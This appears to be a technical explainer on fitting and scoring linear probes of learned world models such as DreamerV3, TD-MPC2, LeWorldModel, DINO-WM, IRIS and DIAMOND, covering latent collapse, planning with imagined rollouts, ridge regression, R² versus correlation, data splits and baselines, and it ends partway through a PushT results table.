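# Linear probes of learned world models: what they show about representations and about imagined futures

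## What a world model is and what good imagination means

A world model is a learned network that an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. It turns observations, usually camera images or video-game frames, into an internal state and predicts how that state changes when the agent acts. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning build world models so that an agent can test actions in prediction, where a mistake wastes only computing time, before taking them in the world. The internal state is a vector of numbers called a latent, and nobody assigns its entries a meaning in advance. To find out what a latent contains, researchers often freeze the model's weights and fit a linear probe, a small regression that predicts a known quantity, such as the position of a block on a table, from the latents. Probes often score very well, but whether a good score is evidence about the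 futures the model predicts depends on which part of the model the probe uses.

### The parts of the model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, write the two core parts in a general form. The encoder turns real observations x and past actions a into a latent z:

zₜ = h(x₁, …, xₜ; a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The dynamics model, which some papers call the predictor, takes that latent and the next action and outputs a guess at the following latent (the hat marks a prediction):

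ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ)

The encoder may use the whole history because a single image shows where a pendulum is but not how fast it is swinging. Some encoders take only the current frame, and the dynamics model handles the history instead.

Many models add heads, small networks that compute something from the latent. A reward head predicts the immediate reward, a value head predicts the discounted sum of rewards still to come, and a decoder rebuilds the image. If a head's error flows back into the encoder during training, the head influences what information the latent keeps. Researchers can also train a decoder separately, just to view latents as images, without affecting the rest of the model.

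An encoded state is a latent that the encoder computes from real observations. An imagined state is a latent that the dynamics model produces without access to the corresponding observation. A rollout is a chain of imagined states, produced by feeding each one back into the dynamics model with another action.

Papers on the Dreamer family of agents use other names for the same distinction. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) calls the encoded state the posterior, because it uses the current image, and the imagined state the prior, because it is a prediction of the posterior made without that image. Both also depend on a recurrent memory of earlier latents and actions. A Dreamer rollout starts from a posterior and continues with priors only, and modelling errors can accumulate during the rollout, as *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical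 AI* (2026) notes.

### The model families

The families differ mainly in the training signal that shapes the latent. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) applies DreamerV3 to more than 150 tasks with one configuration. DreamerV3 has a decoder and a reward head, so its latents must hold enough information to reconstruct the image. Its loss also pulls the prior toward the posterior and, with a tenth of the weight, the posterior toward the prior, which makes the encoded states somewhat easier to predict.

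TD-MPC2 has no decoder. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, argue that accurate prediction of raw images over long horizons is hard and does not necessarily lead to good control, so they train the latent to predict the next latent, the reward and the value. Nothing in that loss rewards keeping details that matter to none of the three. (TD-MPC2 also has a "policy prior", a network that proposes actions. It is unrelated to Dreamer's prior.)

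IRIS and DIAMOND predict images. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduced IRIS, in which an autoencoder turns each frame into a short string of discrete tokens. A Transformer then predicts the next frame's tokens one after another, along with the reward and whether the episode ends. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) introduced DIAMOND, in which a diffusion model generates the next frame from noise without using tokens, given past frames and actions. A separate network predicts the reward and whether the episode ends. DIAMOND carries no compact latent from frame to frame, so a probe has to read the activations inside the network.

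DINO-WM and LeWorldModel (LeWM) learn from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and predict only latents, without reward or reconstruction. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) takes its encoder from DINOv2, an image network pretrained on a large image collection, keeps it frozen and trains only the dynamics model. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder and the dynamics model together from pixels, with a latent of 192 numbers and about 15 million parameters in all. Because neither model learns a reward, the user specifies a task by giving an image of the goal.

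### Collapse, and the regulariser against it

Training an encoder and a dynamics model together on latent prediction alone has a trivial solution. The loss is the squared distance ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖², and both terms come from networks under training. If the encoder maps every image to the same vector, the dynamics model can predict that vector perfectly and bring the loss to zero. This failure, called collapse, makes the latents useless because they carry no information about the images.

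Each family of world models needs some defence against collapse, in which the encoder maps different observations to the same latent. In DreamerV3, the decoder forces latents to differ where images differ, and the loss stops penalising the mismatch between prior and posterior once it falls below a threshold. TD-MPC2 relies on reward and value prediction and blocks gradients through the target latent. DINO-WM cannot collapse in this way because its encoder is frozen.

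LeWM adds a regulariser called SIGReg (Sketched-Isotropic-Gaussian Regularizer), which pushes the distribution of latents toward a standard Gaussian. Testing directly whether points in 192 dimensions follow a Gaussian is difficult, so SIGReg projects them onto 1,024 random directions, compares each one-dimensional projection with the standard normal distribution using the Epps–Pulley test statistic, and averages the results. The Cramér–Wold theorem justifies this shortcut because it shows that the full distribution matches if every one-dimensional projection matches. The total loss is the prediction error plus 0.1 times this average, which penalises an encoder that gives every input the same latent, since those latents have no spread.

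Prediction error can be a misleading measure of a world model's quality. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) report a run in which they removed the regulariser from LeWM. The latents collapsed and prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but planning success, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal, dropped on every task.

### Two uses of imagination

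One use of a world model is to train a policy, a network that maps states to actions. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) defines this practice as learning from rollouts that a learned dynamics model generates and a learned reward model scores, with no contact with the environment during the update. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) trained the original Dreamer agent this way in *Dream to Control*, and DreamerV3, IRIS and DIAMOND use the same method. DreamerV3 starts from encoded states of replayed experience and rolls 16 steps forward, and a value network (the critic) estimates the rewards beyond that horizon. In the real environment, the policy chooses each action based on the current encoded state, without lookahead.

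The other use is search at the moment of decision. LeWM and DINO-WM look for the action sequence whose imagined endpoint lies closest to the goal, with the cost

C = ‖ẑ_H − z_goal‖²

where ẑ_H is the last imagined state of a rollout of H steps and z_goal is the encoded goal image. Both use the cross-entropy method, a way of searching by repeated sampling. With LeWM's settings it runs as follows.

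1. The encoder computes the latents of the current image and of the goal image.
2. The planner draws 300 candidate action sequences from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one.
3. The dynamics model rolls each candidate forward five steps. Each step covers five actions, so a plan spans 25 time steps of the environment.
4. The planner computes the cost C for each candidate and keeps the 30 cheapest, the "elites".
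5. It replaces the mean and variance of the Gaussian with those of the elites and draws 300 new candidates.
6. After 10 such rounds, or up to 30 on PushT (a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position), the mean of the distribution becomes the plan.
7. The agent carries out the plan, encodes the new image and starts again.

The method is not guaranteed to find the best plan. It also relies heavily on imagined states. One plan on PushT can require 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000 of them, while the encoder supplies only the start and the goal. TD-MPC2 searches in a similar way, but it scores each candidate by its predicted rewards plus the predicted value of its last state, and it gives higher-scoring candidates more weight when it averages them.

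### Four properties of imagination quality

"Good imagination" can mean that a model predicts accurately one step ahead, that it predicts accurately over many steps, that its predictions change correctly when the actions change, or that they rank candidate plans in the right order. A model can have one of these properties and lack another.

Accuracy one step ahead is the easiest to measure, since most models train on it. In latent space, though, the error has no physical unit, and as the collapsed LeWM shows, it can shrink because the latents did. There is a theoretical reason to care about it all the same. Timor and colleagues prove that the gap between a policy's return in the real environment and its return in the model is at most

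ε_rew / (1 − γ) + K · ε_dyn

where ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest one-step errors of the reward and dynamics models, γ is the discount factor, and K grows with how sharply the dynamics, the reward and the policy react to small changes in their inputs. The bound needs those reactions to be mild enough that errors do not blow up. It held in all 525 configurations they tried, but at the median it overstated the real gap about 65-fold. It also concerns the worst error over all states and actions, whereas a training loss is an average over recorded ones.

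Accuracy over many steps is harder to achieve than accuracy over one, because the dynamics model has to predict from its own outputs. Latent rollout consistency is one way to measure it, by comparing imagined states with the encoded states of what really happened. One-step error can be a poor guide to performance over long horizons. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) tested three LeWM checkpoints, whose one-step errors spanned a sevenfold range, on TwoRoom, where a dot must pass through a door to reach a target. The more accurate checkpoints reached more goals when the goals were 25 frames away. With goals 100 frames away, the two most accurate checkpoints ended up farther from the goal than random actions did, and the least accurate planned best by a wide margin. The test used one environment and one training seed per checkpoint, so this reversal may not generalize.

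A world model needs to respond correctly to changed actions because a planner uses it to compare possible futures, at most one of which will happen. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, calls this intervention sensitivity and points out that a model that produces the same rollout whatever the agent does is useless for planning, however realistic each frame looks. This failure is easy to miss because a model can predict recorded data well while getting the effect of the action wrong. Recent motion often reveals the next action, and the plausible actions in a given state lead to much the same next state.

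In *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) directly measured how well a model predicts the effect of changing an action. They ran a simulator twice from the same state, changed the action slightly in one run and recorded the difference Δ in outcome. They compared this with the model's predicted difference Δ̂ using the error ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖, in which any constant bias in the predictions cancels. They trained three dynamics models on different data, all using the same frozen TD-MPC2 encoder. A model trained on expert demonstrations and one trained on the same kind of data with noise added to the actions had similar state errors, but the noisy data improved the predicted response to actions by about 16% on a pushing task and 48% on a peg-insertion task. These are early results on two tasks, but they show that models with similar state errors can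 differ in how well they predict the effects of actions.

For a search, a world model ultimately has to be useful for ranking plans. The cross-entropy method uses the scores only to decide which 30 candidates to keep, so errors that don't change the order do no harm. *HaM-World* (2026) explains that more accurate rollouts give more accurate scores, which preserve the order of the candidates. If every score is off by at most ε, the chosen plan is at most 2ε worse than the best candidate, because the scores can overrate the chosen plan by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε.

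The reverse inference, from low average error to good ranking, is weak. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, where they found that the likelihood of one-step predictions did not always correlate with control performance. Min and colleagues show one way this happens. They split the prediction error for a set of candidate plans into a part common to all candidates and a part that differs between them. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the part that differs gave a better ranking than correcting only the common part, even though it left more total error. In a separate test on LeWM, correcting the common part worked better on two tasks, so neither part always matters more.

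Ranking and response to actions seem closely tied. *ATM* (2026) found that, on a task where a robot arm moves a cube, planning success had a rank correlation of 0.50 with latent prediction loss and 0.81 with a measure of how well the action can be identified from the change in the latent.

### Why a probe on encoded states measures none of the four

A probe on encoded states estimates a quantity, such as position at time t, from zₜ, which the encoder computed from a real observation. The dynamics model does not run, so replacing it with one that outputs random states would not change the probe's score.

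Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ran a milder version of that experiment on CartPole, where a cart must swing up and balance a pole. They used the true physical state as the latent and the true simulator as the dynamics model, then added increasing noise to the simulator's transitions. The probes scored perfectly at every noise level, while planning reward and latent rollout consistency fell together. Probes on encoded states also can't distinguish the three dynamics models of Gaggar and colleagues, which have no artificial noise. The models share one encoder, so any such probe must give all three the same score, although they respond differently to actions.

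In DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, the prediction loss also shapes the encoder, so probe scores might correlate with good imagination across models. Whether they do is an empirical question. If the encoded state contains no information about the block's position, a rollout that starts from it can track the block only by chance, although encoding the position does not guarantee accurate tracking. A low score can therefore reveal that the state lacks necessary information, provided the probe could have found it, which depends on how researchers fit and score the probe.

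## How a linear probe is trained and scored

Researchers fit a linear probe after the world model is trained. They freeze the model's weights, record episodes in a simulator that provides the true physical state, and compute the latent at each time step. They then fit a linear regression from latents to state on some of the episodes and score it on the rest. The regression has an exact solution, so most of the choices that affect the score concern the data, the labels and the latents.

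### Data, labels and latents

The policy that collects the episodes determines which states the probe is trained on. To get broad coverage, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps per task with a random policy that starts from widely spread states and sometimes produces bursts of strong actions. A trained controller visits fewer states. In CartPole, for example, the pole stays mostly upright once the controller has swung it up. They repeated the analysis on episodes from each model's own controller and found the same pattern, with small position errors overall and larger velocity errors in models trained on pixels than in models trained on true states. Such episodes are closer to how the model is normally used, but scores are hard to compare because each model has its own test set.

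The simulator supplies the labels, such as joint angles or the position of a block. If a recording lacks them, researchers can obtain them by replaying it in the simulator, as *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) does with robot demonstrations. For Atari games, *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) reads the labels from the console's memory. If a label is binary, such as whether the robot is holding an object, the probe is a linear classifier instead of a linear regression.

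A regression on degrees treats 359° and 1° as far apart, although they describe almost the same orientation. A probe that cannot tell them apart does best by predicting 180°, the opposite direction. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore fit one probe for cos θ and another for sin θ, then recover the angle by applying the two-argument arctangent, atan2(sin θ, cos θ), to the two predictions. They measure the error along the shorter way around the circle.

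Researchers also have to decide which numbers inside the model to treat as the latent. For TD-MPC2 and LeWM, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use the encoder's output, which has 512 entries in TD-MPC2 and 192 in LeWM. For DreamerV3, they join the 512 numbers of the recurrent memory to 1,024 probabilities from the posterior. Using probabilities instead of sampled categories keeps sampling noise out of the probe's input. DINO-WM keeps one vector for each image patch, and Maes and colleagues put the number of vectors at about 200 times LeWM's. A probe can take all the patch vectors side by side, which multiplies the number of coefficients to fit, or take their average, which can lose information about where things are in the image.

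In a deep network, a probe's score also depends on the layer it is fitted to. Zhang fits a separate probe at every layer of IRIS and DIAMOND. In DIAMOND, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout fails at the early layers and works well at the narrowest one. Researchers who report the best layer should choose it and score it on different data, or the probe will look slightly better than it is.

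A latent computed from a single frame contains little information about velocity. For LeWM trained on pixels, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore give their nonlinear probe a window of three successive latents, [zₜ₋₂; zₜ₋₁; zₜ]. This matches the input to LeWM's dynamics model, which also uses several past frames on most tasks. A low velocity score from a single LeWM latent would be weak evidence that the model as a whole lacks access to velocity.

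### The ridge regression

A linear probe predicts a label y from a latent z with d entries as ŷ = w·z + b, where w is a vector of d weights and b is a constant. Most papers fit it by ridge regression, which chooses w and b to minimise the squared error on n labelled latents plus a penalty on large weights:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·zᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

To solve this, subtract the mean from the latents and from the labels, stack the centred latents as the rows of an n × d matrix Z, and collect the centred labels in a vector y. The minimum is then at

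w = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ Zᵀy,  b = ȳ − w·z̄

where I is the identity matrix and ȳ and z̄ are the original means. With several labels, researchers repeat the calculation for each one.

Setting λ to zero gives ordinary least squares, which Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use for their linear probes. Least squares has no unique solution if there are fewer labelled latents than entries, or if some entries are exact combinations of others, because ZᵀZ then has no inverse. Any positive λ makes the solution unique.

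Ridge regression shrinks the probe's weights most in directions where the latents vary least. Along each principal direction of the latents, it multiplies the least-squares weight by s² / (s² + λ), where λ is the penalty and s² is the sum of the squared centred latents along that direction. If every entry has variance one, s² averages n, the number of latents, so with 16,000 latents a penalty of 1 changes almost nothing in a typical direction. If the model stores a quantity in a direction where the latents barely vary, a strong penalty can hide it, while a very weak one lets the probe put large weights on noise.

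Published values of the penalty λ span six orders of magnitude. Zhang uses 1, *FlexiWorld* (2026) uses 0.01, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, use 0.0001, and *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) uses 0.000001. These values are not directly comparable, because the effect of λ depends on the number of samples and the scale of the latents. When the latents are small, the probe needs larger weights to make the same prediction, so the penalty is larger. Standardising each latent entry to mean zero and variance one removes most of this difference. *FlexiWorld* standardises with means and standard deviations from the fitting data alone, which keeps information about the test data out of the fit.

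### Error, R² and correlation

Three measures are common. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² over the test data, in squared units of the label. R² compares that error with the error of always guessing the mean:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, always guessing the mean gives 0, and a probe that does worse than that has a negative R². The Pearson correlation r is the covariance of labels and predictions divided by the product of their standard deviations. It measures how closely the points (yᵢ, ŷᵢ) follow some rising straight line, whether or not that line is ŷ = y.

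Suppose the true positions of a block are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and a probe predicts 12, 19, 29 and 41. The errors are 2, −1, −1 and 1, and their squares sum to 7. The squared distances of the true positions from their mean of 25 sum to 500, so R² = 1 − 7/500 = 0.986. Adding 20 to every prediction raises the sum of squared errors to 1,647 and lowers R² to 1 − 1,647/500 ≈ −2.29. The correlation stays the same because shifting every prediction by the same amount doesn't affect it.

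| True positions | Predictions | MSE | r | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 12, 19, 29, 41 | 1.75 | 0.993 | 0.986 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 32, 39, 49, 61 | 411.75 | 0.993 | −2.29 |
| 23, 24, 26, 27 | 25, 23, 25, 28 | 1.75 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

The four errors are the same in the last row as in the first, but R² drops to 0.30 because the true positions lie closer together, which makes guessing their mean more accurate. R² values are therefore hard to compare between datasets in which the block moves by different amounts.

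The relation between error and correlation is exact. If σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of labels and predictions, then

MSE = (mean of ŷ − mean of y)² + (σ̂ − rσ)² + (1 − r²)σ²

The first term is the error from a constant offset, the second is the error from predictions with the wrong spread, and the third is the error that remains after correcting both. Of the three, correlation determines only the third, expressed as a share of the variance.

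This explains an odd entry in the probe results of Maes and colleagues. A linear probe on DINO-WM's latents predicts the agent's location on PushT with a correlation of 0.977 but a mean squared error of 1.888. The labels appear to have variance one, because LeWM's error on the same quantity is 0.052, close to the 0.051 given by 1 − r² for its correlation of 0.974. The match is equally close for PLDM, another world model that predicts latents. By the same rule, DINO-WM's error should be about 0.045. The reported error is some 40 times larger and implies an R² of roughly −0.89, so nearly all of the error must come from an offset or a wrong spread in the probe's predictions.

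An offset seems more likely than a wrong spread. The paper gives the error as 1.888 ± 0.500, and if that range describes variation between frames, most frames have errors of similar size. A wrong spread would give small errors near the average position and large ones toward the edges. Either way, DINO-WM ranks first of the three models by correlation and last by error. The high correlation is good evidence that the latents encode the position in nearly linear form, since a few labelled frames would be enough to correct an offset, but it does not show that this probe predicts the position accurately.

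Maes and colleagues report both measures, so readers can see the discrepancy. *LiND-JEPA* (2026) scores its linear probe by correlation alone, which would not reveal a constant offset in the predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider report the mean absolute error in degrees, centimetres or similar units, and also as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. The control can learn little beyond a typical value, so 100% means that the latent did not help.

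An average score over several quantities can hide the score for the one of interest. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* scores static and dynamic quantities separately. On LIBERO, a set of robot manipulation tasks, linear probes on one video autoencoder reach an R² of 0.972 for static object properties and 0.610 for dynamic ones. In *PhyLatent* (2026), which adds physical labels to LeWM's training, the R² for the full state on the cube task rises from 0.744 with LeWM to 0.874. The improvement is uneven. The R² for the pose of the end effector, the robot's hand, rises from 0.654 to 0.982, but the R² for the pose of the cube, which the robot has to move, rises only from 0.779 to 0.789.

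### Splitting by episode

Neighbouring frames of an episode are nearly identical. If researchers assign frames to the fitting and test sets at random, most test frames can have a close neighbour in the fitting set, and the probe can score well by recognising the episode. The risk is greatest for quantities that hardly change within an episode, such as a block's position before the robot touches it. Two hundred frames of a resting block supply one position, so the number of independent examples is closer to the number of episodes than to the number of frames.

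The remedy is to keep all frames from an episode in the same set. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider fit the probe on 80% of the episodes and test it on the rest. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) divides 10,000 episodes into 7,000 for fitting, 1,500 for validation and 1,500 for testing, and takes eight frames from each episode. With validation episodes, researchers can choose a penalty or a layer without using the test data. Zhang uses five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, but does not specify whether frames from the same episode stay in the same fold.

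Random splits inflate scores by widely varying amounts. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026) probes LeWM for the agent's position in TwoRoom and finds an R² of about 0.998 with a random split of frames. Refitting the probe without any of the evaluation trajectories still gives an R² between 0.9975 and 0.9979 on those trajectories. The inflation was probably small because the probe used 20,000 frames from a collection of 10,000 episodes, or about two per episode, so few test frames had a close neighbour in the fitting set.

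*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) compares ways to split data into training and test sets for probes on language models that read long random sequences. The median R² is 0.986 with a random split of positions, 0.970 when the probe is trained on one stretch and tested on the rest, and 0.976 when it is tested on new sequences. These differences are small, but for one type of sequence the leak in the random split hid a trend that both stricter splits showed, in which the score fell steadily as a parameter of the sequence increased.

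Studies that decode mental states from brain recordings have the same problem. *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy* traces it to samples from a single trial appearing in both the training and test sets. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* cites brain-imaging research in which testing on single left-out samples overestimated performance by up to 43% compared with independent test data. That figure does not transfer to world models, because those studies use classifiers on noisy signals, but it is a reason not to assume that the leak is negligible.

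An encoder may have trained on the episodes used to test its probe. *FlexiWorld* holds test episodes out of the probe's training but not out of the world model's. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* tests encoders on benchmarks that none of them trained on. If a score is meant to predict behaviour in new situations, neither the probe nor the encoder should have trained on the test episodes.

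A single split also gives no estimate of the score's uncertainty. The same paper repeats the fit over five random splits of the episodes and reports the mean and standard deviation, for example 0.826 ± 0.002 for the static state of the end effector. This standard deviation reflects only the choice of episodes. Retraining the same world model from a different random start can also change its latents, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider train four copies of every model.

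### Sample size and rare states

A probe with too few labelled latents can miss a quantity that the latent does contain. *PhyLatent* shows how strong this effect is with a ridge probe on the frozen latents of LeWM, fitted on increasing shares of the available data:

| Share of the fitting data | R² for LeWM | R² for *PhyLatent* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.268 | 0.610 |
| 5% | 0.633 | 0.836 |
| 10% | 0.694 | 0.854 |
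| 25% | 0.727 | 0.866 |
| 100% | 0.744 | 0.874 |

The full fitting set has at most 8,400 latents, so 1% of it is at most 84, fewer than the 192 weights the probe must fit. The gap between the two models shrinks from 0.34 to 0.13 as the data grow. With little data, the score partly measures how easily a probe can find a quantity, so a comparison between models should show that their scores have levelled off as data are added. This matters more when latents differ in size, because the probe for the larger latent has more weights. A probe on DreamerV3's 1,536 entries has eight times as many weights as one on LeWM's 192, so it can capture more information but also overfit more.

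Keeping only the directions in which the latents vary most reduces the number of weights. *LiND-JEPA* fits its probe on the first 24 principal components. This stabilises the fit, but the probe cannot recover a quantity that the model stores in a low-variance direction. A strong penalty can have the same effect.

More frames do not help if they all show the same situations. *PhyLatent* used 300 pairs of Cube frames for planning tests, with the frames in each pair 25 steps apart. In a quarter of the pairs, the cube had moved less than 0.04 centimetres. A probe can score well on such data while making large errors in the few frames where the robot lifts or drops the cube, and those frames may matter most for planning. Researchers can check for these errors by scoring those frames separately, or by collecting data with a policy that produces more of them.

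### Probes for actions, rewards and values

The same regression works for quantities other than the physical state, but some of them need additional inputs. For instance, a probe for the action at time t needs the latents before and after the action, because the action is a property of the change between them. Wang and colleagues use the following inputs, where square brackets mean that the vectors are concatenated.

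| Quantity | Input to the probe | What the label depends on |
|---|---|---|
| State at time t | zₜ | the simulator |
| Action | [zₜ, zₜ₊₁] | what the agent did |
| Action toward a goal | [zₜ, z_goal] | the demonstrator's way of reaching the goal |
| Reward | [zₜ, aₜ] | the task |
| Value | zₜ | the task and the later behaviour of the policy |

The action probe can subtract one latent from the other by giving them opposite weights. Both latents come from the encoder, so a good score shows that the action can be recovered from successive observations. The goal-action probe's task is harder because several actions may lead to the same goal, and a regression trained on all of them tends to predict their average. *FlexiWorld* uses a similar probe to predict the expert's next five actions, and another to predict how many steps separate the current observation from the goal.

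A linear probe for reward adds a contribution from the latent to a contribution from the action and cannot multiply the two. If the reward depended on force times speed, for example, the probe could fail to predict it even with both factors in its input. A value label depends on the rewards that followed in the recording. An expert and a random policy can pass through the same state and then collect very different rewards, so a value probe also reflects which policy collected the data.

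The reward and value labels of Wang and colleagues show why such definitions matter. They calculated the reward label from the distance to a goal state instead of using the environment's own reward, and their value label sums these substitute rewards. The probe does not receive the goal as an input, so some error is unavoidable wherever the goal varies. They also report that their code read the wrong coordinates of the state vector, so the labels did not measure the block's pose as intended. They keep the affected model only as an exploratory comparison.

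R² can be low or even negative when a latent holds little information that a probe can use. In their probes of a version of LeWM trained without its regulariser, whose latents had collapsed, R² on held-out data was 0.14 for the action, −0.67 for the goal action and −6.14 for the state. For ordinary LeWM, it was 0.86, 0.78 and 0.90 respectively.

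## What probes have found in world models, and the baselines that matter

Published probes often predict object positions from a world model's representations with an R² or correlation above 0.9. Such a score is hard to interpret alone, because the same probe might do equally well on the raw image or on the output of an untrained network. Researchers therefore also run the probe on baselines like these, and what a result shows depends on which baselines it beats.

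### Atari labels and untrained encoders

Many probing studies use Atari games because the console keeps the state of a game in only 128 bytes of memory. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used commented disassemblies of the games' code to find which bytes hold quantities such as the positions of the ball and the enemies, the score and the time left on the clock. They labelled 22 games this way.

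They then froze several image encoders and trained a linear classifier for each quantity, with one class for each of the 256 values a byte can take. They fitted each classifier on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000, none of which appeared in the fitting set. They dropped quantities that hardly vary, because a classifier can predict those by always giving the same answer. The table shows some of their F1 scores on frames from an agent that acts at random. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

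| Encoder | All quantities | Small objects | Score, clock and lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the most common value) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Untrained convolutional network | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| ST-DIM | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Trained on the labels | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

The untrained network scores about three times as high as guessing. Its random convolutional filters distort an image but keep neighbouring regions together, so a classifier can still find much of what the frame showed. The variational autoencoder learned to reconstruct the frames, yet it scores slightly lower than the untrained network. Comparing the autoencoder only with guessing would overstate how much training had taught it about the games.

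Small objects such as balls and missiles are the exception. The untrained network scores 0.19 on them, hardly better than guessing, while ST-DIM, Anand and colleagues' contrastive training method, reaches 0.51. A high probe score for a small moving object is therefore better evidence that the encoder learned something from training than a high probe score for the scoreboard.

### IRIS and DIAMOND on Breakout and Pong

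Zhang used these labels to probe IRIS and DIAMOND, the two world models that predict images, on Breakout and Pong. For each game, Zhang collected 10,000 frames and extracted each model's internal state at every layer. IRIS's layers were the image tokenizer and the ten Transformer layers, and DIAMOND's were the successive stages of its U-Net, a network that narrows to a bottleneck and widens again. Zhang then fitted a ridge regression and a small neural network to predict each quantity from each layer. The table gives the results for Breakout, with the ridge probe at its best layer for each model.

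| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

The highest R² values in this table are for the paddle and the score, where probes of both models exceed 0.99. Probes of the raw pixels also exceed 0.99, so these results are no evidence that the models learned anything.

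There is a simple reason why pixels work so well for the paddle. Suppose the paddle covers N pixels of brightness 1 and everything else has brightness 0. If Iₚ is the brightness of pixel p and xₚ is its horizontal coordinate, the centre of the paddle is at

x = (1/N) Σₚ xₚIₚ

which is a linear function of the pixels. The game's score is close to linear too. Each brick has a fixed place and a fixed value in points, so a probe can add up the values of the missing bricks.

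Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to read any probe score relative to a floor and a ceiling:

U = (R² of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the R² that simple inputs allow, and the ceiling is the highest R² that the full input allows. For the paddle in Breakout, the floor from pixels is 0.9989 and the ceiling is at most 1, so the gap between them is at most 0.0011. The floor varies by 0.0006 between folds, so the test cannot distinguish a model that tracks the paddle from one that merely passes on the image.

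The ball's position is the only quantity that linear probes predict clearly better from the models' internal states than from the pixels. The image does contain the ball, despite the negative pixel scores, and the formula for the paddle would work for the ball too if nothing else in the frame changed. But the ball covers very few pixels, the bricks change during play, and a 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, more than the 8,000 frames available for each fit. The pixel probe therefore probably overfits. A stronger penalty could bring its score at least close to 0, since a probe can always predict a constant, and more frames might raise it further. The result still shows that, with this amount of data, the models have made the ball easier for a linear probe to find.

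The untrained-model baseline is less convincing. Its four scores are almost identical, as one would expect if the probe's input were unrelated to the frame. Anand and colleagues found that an untrained network that receives the frame usually preserves some of it, and pixels alone reveal the paddle almost perfectly. This baseline therefore looks too weak for beating it to prove much.

The scores by layer show that the probe's success on IRIS comes mostly from the tokenizer. The tokenizer already gives an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the ten Transformer layers raise it by 0.02. The probe would therefore do nearly as well if the Transformer, which makes the predictions, had learned nothing about the game. Zhang suggests that the tokenizer encodes where things are and the Transformer handles how they change, but acknowledges that probes on single frames cannot fully evaluate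 that idea.

DIAMOND's results vary more across stages. For the ball's horizontal position, the linear probe has an R² as low as −1.45 in the early stages, rising to 0.78 at the deepest stage before the bottleneck and 0.81 at the bottleneck. Its R² falls in the later stages, though the nonlinear probe still does well there.

Both models score higher on Pong than on Breakout, with an R² for the ball of 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. Zhang attributes this to the simpler scene, which has no bricks. A simpler scene also makes the pixel baseline stronger, so the higher scores may not be stronger evidence, and the published baselines cover only Breakout. However, the untrained network of Anand and colleagues had an F1 of only 0.17 on Pong, against 0.51 on Breakout. This suggests that the ball in Pong is not trivial to find, although the F1 averages over several quantities.

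Zhang concludes that world models develop structured, approximately linear representations of the game's state, and tests whether the models use these representations by shifting hidden states along the probe's direction. On their own, the probe scores support that conclusion for the ball in Breakout, although in IRIS the ball's linear representation comes mostly from the tokenizer.

### LeWorldModel on PushT

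Maes and colleagues probed LeWM on PushT, the task with the T-shaped block, and compared it with DINO-WM and PLDM. Like LeWM, PLDM trains its encoder and dynamics model together from pixels, but with many more loss terms. The table shows each linear probe's correlation, followed by its mean squared error.

| Quantity | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent location | 0.974 / 0.052 | 0.955 / 0.090 | 0.977 / 1.888 |
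| Block location | 0.986 / 0.029 | 0.938 / 0.122 | 0.997 / 0.006 |
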